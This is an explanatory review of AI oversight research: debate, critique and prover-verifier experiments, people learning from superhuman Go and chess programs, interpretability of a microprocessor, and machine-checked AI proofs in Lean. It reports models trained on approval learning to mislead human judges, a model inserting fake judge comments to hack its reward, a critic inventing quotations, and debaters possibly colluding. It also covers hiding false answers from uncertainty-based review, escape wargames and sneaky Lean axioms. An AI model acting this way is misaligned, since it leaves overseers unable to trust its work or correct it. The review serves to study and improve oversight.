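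The results depend heavily on what a procedure is compared with. A common baseline is *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Researchers usually make the system argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50 percent. In *open consultancy*, the system argues for the answer it prefers. If it is right 90 percent of the time, a judge who always believes it scores 90 percent. A procedure can therefore beat ordinary consultancy and still do worse than taking the AI system's word. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that experiments built around debate do not carry over to other oversight procedures.

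### How the procedures work

| Procedure | Who speaks | What the judge sees | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two AI systems, for opposite answers, usually over several rounds | The question and both sides' arguments | Winning the judge's verdict |
| Critique | One system proposes an answer and another comments on it | The problem, the answer and the critique | The proposer if the judge accepts the answer, the critic if the judge rejects it |
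| Prover-verifier training | A "helpful" prover writes correct solutions and a "sneaky" one writes wrong solutions | A small model, the verifier, sees one solution at a time | Each prover for getting its kind of solution accepted, the verifier for telling right from wrong |
| Training on approval | One system answers | The question and the answer | The judge's approval |

In most of the experiments, researchers instruct existing models to play the roles, without training them to do so, and measure how often the judge is right. This is a sensible first check, but it doesn't show what a system would learn if it were rewarded thousands of times for winning.

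### Debates before judges who lack information

The early successes of debate came from experiments in which judges could not read the text being debated. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people play the debaters, who could show the judges quotations from a hidden story. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the mistakes in consultancy to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

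*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which two AI debaters argued for opposing answers to a question and a weaker judge chose between them. Human judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help, and weaker AI judges did so 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they did the same for consultants, which argue for one answer without an opponent.

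In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael later pointed out that the AI judge in the consultancies agreed with the consultant about 90 percent of the time, which probably exaggerated the contrast. In a follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a judge whose confidence better matched how often it was right. Debate was still the only procedure in which more skilled AI systems made the judge significantly more accurate.

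When a story is hidden from the judge, debaters who can quote it help partly by supplying the missing text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested weak AI judges on mathematics, code and logic problems that the judges could see in full. Judges were still more accurate with debate than with a consultant assigned an answer to defend, but they were not consistently more accurate than when they answered alone. These results are more relevant to artifacts from far more capable systems, because people will often be able to see the whole design but not understand it.

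### Judges with opinions of their own

The judges in the 2023 experiment had no prior opinion about the stories. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead recruited 68 people with existing views about COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after three rounds with AI systems that cited sources. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy changed it little, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

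Only 49 percent of judges who began with the right answer kept it after a single consultant argued for the wrong one. Debate was clearly better than consultancy for people with mainstream views. Consultancy also helped sceptics, so for them the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The newest study with human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026). Its 507 participants each judged one case under one of several procedures. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific developments, such as mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image molecules), and the researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued opposite sides in three turns of at most 100 words each.

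Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after consultancy, though the fall could easily be due to chance. This extends the case for debate to people who have to give up a mistaken belief, and to debaters with no private document to quote from. The result is modest, because guessing would score 50 percent. The debate group also happened to start well below that, so if some first answers were guesses, part of the rise may be a return towards 50 percent. The debaters also knew many facts that the judges didn't, so the study doesn't show that debate helps people with reasoning they cannot follow.

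Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of small groups of judges, giving more weight to confident members, and accuracy after debate reached 65.3 percent. Letting the judges talk to each other after the debate did not improve accuracy. Confident verdicts were more often right. Of those that people gave with at least 85 percent confidence, 75 percent were correct, but these made up little more than a quarter of the total.

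AI judges did not benefit in the same way. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 percent but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 percent. On panels of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's answer about twice as often when they were right as when they were wrong. On panels of different models, outnumbered judges switched more often when they were wrong. This fits the general point that repeating the same kind of check adds little, but the mixed panels also used different personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference.

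### People who defer to the AI system

In these debates, one side deliberately argued for a wrong answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied the more ordinary case where an AI system gives its real answer and is usually right. They asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person got four questions, and the system's answer was right on exactly three. People scored 55 percent alone and 71 percent after questioning the system, but they would have scored 75 percent by always accepting its answer.

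Half the participants first read the system's arguments for both possible answers. They did not clearly do better overall, but they did do better on the questions the system got wrong. In a second experiment, people became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were false.

In a more encouraging experiment from 2022, people working with an AI system outperformed both people alone and the system alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest that participants mostly gave their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the system when they didn't. That is a reasonable strategy for a quiz, but it only works while people know things that the system does not.

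People can add more if they concentrate on the cases where the system is unsure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having raters mark 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models as accurate or not. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time and individual people 75.1 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least sure, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, and a majority vote of several people was right 71.3 percent of the time. Letting people decide those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

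The researchers then tried giving people different parts of the fact-checker's work. Seeing its search results and quoted evidence helped people when the fact-checker was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong, and the combined accuracy reached 91.3 percent. Adding its reasoning and verdict helped more when it was right but misled people when it was wrong, so there was no reliable gain overall. Showing people an argument for each answer, in effect a one-round debate, did not help either.

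The benefit disappeared when the researchers went back to the same pool of raters, who had become much better at the task and scored 82.7 percent on their own. The evidence no longer helped them, and the full output, with verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. The method also depends on the AI system's uncertainty being a good guide to its errors. The researchers measured that uncertainty by sampling the fact-checker 50 times and checking how often its answers agreed. A deceptive system could get a false claim through by giving the same wrong answer every time, and no human would review it.

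### When a critic helps

A critic can show a judge the evidence that matters, such as an input on which a program fails. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles with exact answers. A strong model proposed a solution, a copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. For comparison, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. This was a fairer comparison than consultancy with assigned answers because no model had to defend an answer it judged to be false.

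The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, where judges' scores rose by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points and judges also approved fewer wrong solutions. It had no effect in the other two, where scores changed by 1.4 and −0.2 points. The scores give equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by saying that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims rather than just summarising them. Neither condition held where the critic failed to help, and the judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The same group extended the work to mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) and found that machine-generated labels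 of right and wrong answers in other datasets were often mistaken, which can make a good judge score badly.

If the explanation is right, a far more capable critic would easily meet the condition about telling right from wrong, but people might not be able to check its objections. They can check an objection to a program by running the program on the input that supposedly breaks it, but they may have no equivalent test for an objection to a theory of materials or a plan for an economy.

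Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these experiments, and a single critique gave most of the benefit. Using one critique and no rebuttals would take less work, but these results may not hold once critics are trained to win.

### What systems learn when a judge rewards them

A system trained on a judge's approval can adapt to the judge's weaknesses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) rewarded models for answers that people would be likely to approve of, without telling the models to mislead anyone. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard form of this training. People with limited time then assessed the answers, which had become more convincing but not more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems.

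The researchers also tried rewarding models for answers that were actually correct. Wrongly accepted answers then rose much less, which is good evidence that the reward for approval, and not training as such, caused most of the increase. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different setting, where approval training increased the number of top ratings by 48 percent but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead.

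Prover-verifier training is meant to reward work that is easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied it to school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Rewarding a model only for correct answers makes its solutions harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when checking heavily optimised solutions as when checking less optimised ones. The researchers therefore trained a small verifier together with the helpful and sneaky provers described above, over several rounds.

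As training went on, people became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions and worse at checking the sneaky prover's, even though only the small model had checked solutions during training. A developer would release only the helpful prover, but someone who receives a clear, well-organised solution from an untrusted system doesn't know which kind of prover wrote it.

Accuracy also fell, a loss researchers call the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid it: one model solves the problem, and a separate model translates the solution into a form that is easier to check. The solver's accuracy does not suffer, but nobody has yet measured at scale how much the translations help human readers.

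The best evidence so far on debate as a training method comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge. Training did not use the correct answers, so the researchers could use them to check whether the model was learning mathematics or learning to fool the judge.

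Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising, while the model's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments written as if by the judge into its solutions, and by 60 percent of the way through training it did this almost every time. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

The researchers then trained the same model to also play a critic, rewarding it whenever the judge rejected the solution. This kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer and prevented the fall in accuracy. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because someone without the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

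The critic was not reliably honest either. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but made subtle errors harder to explain. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, so rebuttals may help more in training than Elasky and colleagues found they did in a single exchange.

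Kenton and colleagues also rewarded a critic for persuading the judge of the truth, whether by defending a solution or attacking it. The critic improved slowly, although a version trained only to classify solutions learned to do so well. A system can therefore identify a wrong answer and still have trouble convincing a weaker judge that it is wrong. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used a substitute for training that takes less computation, generating several contributions and keeping the most successful. Kenton and colleagues report that adding a critic improved accuracy there too, but that optimising the critic added little.

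### How success changes with the gap

Few experiments vary the gap in ability systematically. Engels and colleagues did so in four games with many pairs of models, then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher in general ability. They allowed for a chain of overseers, in which each system vets a somewhat stronger one, and chose the best number of steps.

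| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the player with a secret role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

A judge who picks sides at random gets 50 percent in debate, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others. Success in the other games falls further as the overseen system gets stronger. These numbers come from lines fitted to the results of a few simple games, so they are better evidence that success falls than of how fast it would fall elsewhere. In the code game, for instance, more capable models won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no better hidden.

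Debate may work best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, it could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or when judge and debaters were the same model. Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern among their AI judges, but their human judges, who were presumably furthest behind the debaters, benefited. People and small models differ in many other ways, so these results don't establish how far behind the debaters people can be and still benefit.

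The capability gaps in these experiments are all small compared with the gap between humans and far more capable AI systems. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems itself, and the model it supervised peaked at about 75 percent. The widest gap that Elasky and colleagues tested was between a judge that solved 12.5 percent of the puzzles and a proposer that solved 62.5 percent. Even in that pairing, both models came from the same developer, and the judge could at least understand what a correct solution would look like. No experiment has paired a judge with a system that uses concepts the judge had never encountered.

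### Known answers and assigned lies

Researchers need the right answers to score a judge, so these experiments leave out most of the work people would want a far more capable system to do. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect where no objective answer exists, as in value judgements or open-ended research. The judge in their experiments could fall back on working out the answer itself, which a person judging a new theory may be unable to do.

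The systems in these experiments also did not choose to deceive. In some, researchers told a debater or consultant which side to take, and in others, models picked up misleading habits because training rewarded them. A system with its own reasons to deceive could lie only on the questions where the judge was weakest, and an average over randomly assigned questions would not reveal how often those lies succeed. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average, not worst-case, performance.

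Honest arguments may also have had an unfair advantage. Khan and colleagues note that ordinary training makes models good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for incorrect ones. A system trained or motivated to deceive would not have that handicap. Engels and colleagues also point out that advanced debaters might cooperate to fool the judge rather than expose each other.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed their model to give wrong answers. Early in training it sometimes revealed that it was supposed to be wrong, and the reward for convincing the judge soon led it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. They call this a mild test. An instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a goal the system has learned, particularly if it can recognise when giving the right answer is the best way to keep that goal.

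## Experiments on learning from superhuman systems and taking machines apart

Chess and Go programs have played better than any human for years, and some of their ideas may be new to humans. The experiments on debate and critique don't cover that situation. Games also make checking easy, because anyone can see who won. Learning how the winner plays is a separate problem, and researchers have tested whether grandmasters, professional Go players and volunteers can do it.

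### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) searched its neural network for ideas missing from human play. They then tried to teach some of these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

The network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, so a position can have more or less of it.

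1. They collected positions where the choice of move was difficult enough that a stronger and a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed. For each one they took the line of play that the program preferred and a line that it had considered and rejected.
2. They searched for a direction $v$, using as few of the numbers as possible, for which $v \cdot z^+ > v \cdot z^-$. Here $z^+$ is the network's list for a position on the preferred line and $z^-$ is the list for the matching position on the rejected line.
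3. To test for novelty, they compared each direction with patterns in the network's response to top human games and to AlphaZero's own games. They kept it only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games accounted for it better.
4. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept only if this pupil then chose better moves in new positions than a pupil trained on unrelated ones.

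The grandmasters first tried to solve positions illustrating the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in the same positions, without a verbal explanation, and finally tried new positions built around the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and its result a proof of concept. Each test had only a dozen or so positions, so one extra right answer could raise a score by about eight percentage points. The study had no control group of grandmasters who studied other positions between the tests, so some of the gain could have come from practice. Some could also have come from a general feel for the moves AlphaZero tends to choose, since an answer was right if it matched AlphaZero's.

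Because of the fourth step, the grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker program had already learned from examples, so their success is little evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. It does suggest that a capable system could usefully choose its lessons by trying them on a weaker system first.

The study also doesn't show where the concepts stop working. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that the study used only standard chess. It reports that a different chess network, rated around 2,750 in normal play, drops towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. AlphaZero might cope better because, unlike that network, it searches ahead. But a person could learn a system's concepts perfectly and still fail in the same unfamiliar situations as the system.

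### An experiment with a control group

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested learning from a machine on a much simpler task, with 1,155 people. Each participant made ten moves through a network, and each link they followed gained or lost them points. Someone who took the highest-scoring link at every move could earn at most 2,000 points. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points early on to reach links worth 400 each, for a total of up to 2,650.

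The participants formed 30 chains of five generations, with eight players in each generation. In half the chains, three of the first eight players were machines that had learned the best strategy in about five minutes of training. Later players picked someone from the generation before them, watched a replay of that player's moves, copied them and then played on their own.

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human chains discovered the strategy. In 9 of the 15 chains that began with machines, people used it in every later generation, even after the machines had gone, but it died out in the other six. Across all 15 of these chains, about 30 to 50 percent of the players in each later generation also described the strategy in writing, which means that many of them understood the idea as well as copied the moves.

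This is stronger evidence than the chess study that people can learn from a machine what they would rarely find themselves. But the strategy fits in one sentence: "take losses early to reach the big rewards". In pilot experiments, strategies that needed long and exact sequences of moves were too hard for people to learn and pass on. The learners also saw each candidate's average score before choosing whom to copy, and 87 percent chose the highest scorer. The scores gave them a reliable check on the teacher before they understood the strategy, but six chains still lost it.

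### Professional Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. By the end of 2017, other developers had released superhuman programs that professionals could use for study.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each human move, they had KataGo, a superhuman Go program, choose its own move and estimate the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. They scored the human move at 100 minus the difference between those chances in percentage points. If KataGo's move gave a 52 percent chance of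 winning and the human's gave 49 percent, the human move scored 97.

Scores barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues called a move novel if it was the first in its game to create a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game. Before the programs appeared, novel moves scored about 0.61 points below other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09.

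Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves, and Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40 percent of human moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers removed all of these, the remaining moves still showed the improvement.
- By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence never played before, where nobody could have memorised the best reply. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well.
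- Players also improved in their replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves, which would have interrupted any memorised sequence.
- Novelty rose even among moves that KataGo would not have chosen. It also rose when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the earlier record, so that a move copied from a program would be less likely to count as new.

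Rote copying therefore cannot explain the whole change. The cause is less certain, because every professional lived through the same events and no group lacked access to the programs. The long flat period before 2016 makes a coincidence unlikely, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty itself produced the better moves. KataGo is also similar to the programs that players studied with, so the scores partly measure how closely players came to evaluate moves as those programs do. This is a smaller problem in Go than it would be in a field without a final score, because evaluating moves that way wins games.

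*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) found a more modest effect in 118,348 human games played since 1600. The mix of opening moves changed sharply in 2018, but within a few years the rate of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo. The two findings are compatible. Beheim mainly studied the first two moves, where eight combinations account for 90 percent of games and programs had less room to change play. His measure also compared each year with the one before, so the return to the earlier rate means that openings had stopped changing quickly, possibly because players had already learned from the programs.

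### Playing well without knowing why

A Go player can learn to recognise a good kind of move, and use it in positions that no program has shown them, without knowing why it works. MIT Technology Review's *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026) quotes one player as saying that learning from AI is mostly "developing a gut feeling". Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go, says in the same article that top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind the programs' moves. Such intuition lets players adapt, but it helps them less in predicting where a move will fail.

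A match in July 2026 shows how useful memorising can still be. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, starting each game with two extra stones, an advantage of about 18 points. In the second game he chose a long, complicated standard opening. In *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz in an interview that Shin had memorised the right replies from KataGo's own earlier analysis. The sequence filled a whole corner, which left the program less of the board in which to catch up.

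Morse thought that Shin Jinseo calculated variations at least as well as KataGo, but that the program was better at judging which of several promising positions was best. That skill is hard to learn from the program, because the network evaluates positions without giving reasons. The match conditions also favoured Shin. The Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (2026) reported that KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and could not calculate during Shin's turn. Ten years after AlphaGo, the best student of these programs could beat one of them, but with a head start and against a restricted opponent.

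Explanations in words might narrow the gap. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) found that the sequences chess programs recommend are often beyond what most players can follow, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that models can now give reasons for their moves in English. But a fluent reason may have little to do with how the program chose the move. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) uses a better standard. It combines a chess program with a language model to describe the important branches of a strategy, then judges the description by how much it helps players solve puzzles rather than by how convincing it sounds.

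### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience can explain how a system processes information. Nobody knows the right answer for a brain, so Jonas and Kording tried the methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, which the Visual 6502 hobbyists had mapped. The chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console.

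The researchers had a simulation of the chip that gave the state of all 3,510 switching transistors and the voltage on every wire at every moment. They ran three games on it, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as if it were an animal's behaviour.

| Method | What it returned | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their wiring | Groups that store data or control particular parts | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't explain how it computes |
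| Jam each transistor on and see whether a game still starts | 1,560 needed for every game, 186 for only one | Those needed for one game do general jobs such as addition |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the screen | A few with a strong relationship | The ones examined do not directly control brightness |
| Look for transistors that switch together | Weak links between pairs, strong patterns across many | The patterns resemble brain data but do not reveal functions |
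| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether activity in one region predicts activity in another | Some real connections | It also missed a real influence and suggested a false one |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that track the chip's clock and its reading and writing of memory | They do not show what the chip does with these signals |

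An engineering student would say that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, performs an operation such as adding two stored numbers, saves the result and repeats. The part that adds consists of smaller adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy.

The researchers already had all the data, so collecting more would not have helped. The games were one obstacle, because starting even a simple one uses many of the chip's functions at once. The researchers would have learned much more from jamming transistors if they had made the chip repeat a single operation. They also lacked a hypothesis. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them.

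The experiment also shows how a planted flaw could go undetected in this kind of study. Jamming 1,565 of the transistors did not affect whether any of the games started. Most of them presumably matter for something else the chip can do, but a malicious circuit triggered only by a rare input would have given the same result.

### What engineers did differently

Visual 6502 did take this chip apart successfully, and Jonas and Kording's own simulation came from that work. The chip was not beyond human understanding. Jonas and Kording agree, and attribute the failure to the approaches neuroscientists were using. But the Visual 6502 group got the wiring from its photographs and much of the rest from existing knowledge of electronics. One layer of the chip did not show up in the images, so the group inferred another 1,018 transistors from what the circuit would need to work.

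Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had drawn a similar contrast using the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's example of a radio. An engineer traces the parts and draws a circuit diagram, while a biologist removes one component from each of a hundred radios and records what happens. Brown wrote that anyone who has the diagram understands the radio and can reproduce what it does. That may be true of a radio and a reader who knows what resistors and transistors are for. In the microprocessor study, the researchers had the complete diagram, but it did not give them the explanation.

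Another objection is that methods that fail on a processor might still work on a brain, because neurons are noisy and come in hundreds of kinds, and brain regions may be more specialised than regions of a chip. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but answer that most of them should have made the chip easier to analyse, since it is small, predictable and open to any experiment. The comparison with brains matters less for judging whether people could understand an unfamiliar machine. The study shows that several respected methods can produce orderly, repeatable results about a machine without revealing how it works.

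### A teacher, a public record and a silent object

The grandmasters received something close to teaching, because researchers searched the chess system's knowledge for them, discarded what seemed unteachable and produced examples for them to study. Go professionals had a public record of superhuman games and, soon afterwards, programs they could use to analyse any position, so Shin and colleagues' results cannot separate the effect of the games from that of the programs. Researchers studying the chip had complete access to it but no guidance about what to look for.

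Access alone was therefore a poor guide to how much people learned. The grandmasters saw a few dozen positions and improved, while Jonas and Kording had 1.5 gigabytes of data for each second of simulation and could not recover the processor's design. However, the people differed as much as the systems they studied. A world champion can make sense of a new chess idea because it builds on thousands of familiar ones. People studying a device built on principles unknown to them would have no familiar component, such as an adder, to look for.

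In each case, people could also check a result without understanding it. The simulated chip ran real games, which is good evidence that its wiring was right. So people had reproduced the chip in software and checked the copy, even though the neuroscience methods could not explain it. Go players can confirm that a program's move is good by playing on against the program, and still not know why it is good.

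A teacher that chooses the examples can keep others from its pupils. In chess, pupils who learned a misleading lesson would eventually lose games because of it, and they could check the lesson against an independent program. In fields without a score, they would need another test, such as using what they had learned to predict the results of experiments that the teacher had not chosen.

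## AI-found proofs: checked by machine, understood slowly

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and in several cases software confirmed the proof before any person understood it. In May an AI system disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and hundreds more results followed in October. On 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, widely considered the most important open problem in mathematics.

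### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the axioms and the rules of logic. People used to write such proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack balls, took about 20 years of human work and came to 500,000 lines (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

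The proof assistant Lean treats a statement as a type, like the types in a programming language, and a proof as an object of that type. For example, the proof of "if A and B are true, then B and A are true" is a small function that takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns them in the opposite order. To check the proof, Lean works out the type of the function's result and compares it with the type the statement requires. A long proof may involve millions of such comparisons.

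Lean's *kernel* makes the comparisons. People and AI systems can build the proof object by any method, because the kernel examines the finished object and does not rely on whoever built it. Anyone who wants a second check can export the proof as a data file and run it through an *external checker*, a separate program that does the same job as the kernel.

Every proof also depends on axioms, and Lean has three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, and the third lets them choose an element from any nonempty collection. A dishonest producer could add a fourth axiom that assumes the conclusion, or fill a gap with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean allows in unfinished work. Both tricks are easy to spot because a single command lists everything a theorem assumes.

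Lean's logic is about as trustworthy as ordinary mathematics. Logicians already knew that it is consistent if and only if standard set theory plus an assumption about very large infinite sets is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) also proves that any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in that extended set theory. Sets of whole numbers can encode real and complex numbers, so the result applies to the Riemann hypothesis. It does not rule out programming mistakes in the kernel.

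### Four questions about a checked proof

OpenAI's October results ran to 722 papers, many with Lean code. A sign error has since led OpenAI to retract three of the papers that had no code. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who runs a blog for people learning Lean, then set out four questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a theorem.

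Buzzard first asks whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is about positive whole numbers. Buzzard gives this version, which Lean accepts as a well-formed statement:

$$\text{for all } a,b,c,n \in \mathbb{N}, \text{ if } n \ge 3 \text{ then } a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. This mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the statement and the failure would lead people to the error. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous, because a proof of the weaker statement passes every mechanical test. Only a reader who compares the statement with the original theorem will notice that something is missing.

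Such mismatches are common. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it published before all the formal proofs were finished. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website applied the four questions to 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

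Even an expert may have to read a lot to understand a short statement, because every term in it has a definition. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts review. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence against accidental errors, since a mistake in one definition would probably make the classification false, but it is weaker evidence that the producer didn't choose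 definitions to make the theorem easier.

The second question is whether the code compiles. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because a Lean file can contain ordinary program code that might, for example, delete a user's files.

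Buzzard's third question is whether the code proves the statement that people have read. A large library can redefine a symbol, so a familiar-looking theorem may mean something else in Lean. To rule this out, someone writes the intended statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and a comparison program tests whether the library proves exactly that statement. The last question is whether the proof is valid. To check this, people export the proof and run several checkers on it, and they became more careful about doing so after July 2026.

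### The false proof that two checkers accepted

According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof in Lean, made with AI help. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, the main external checker.

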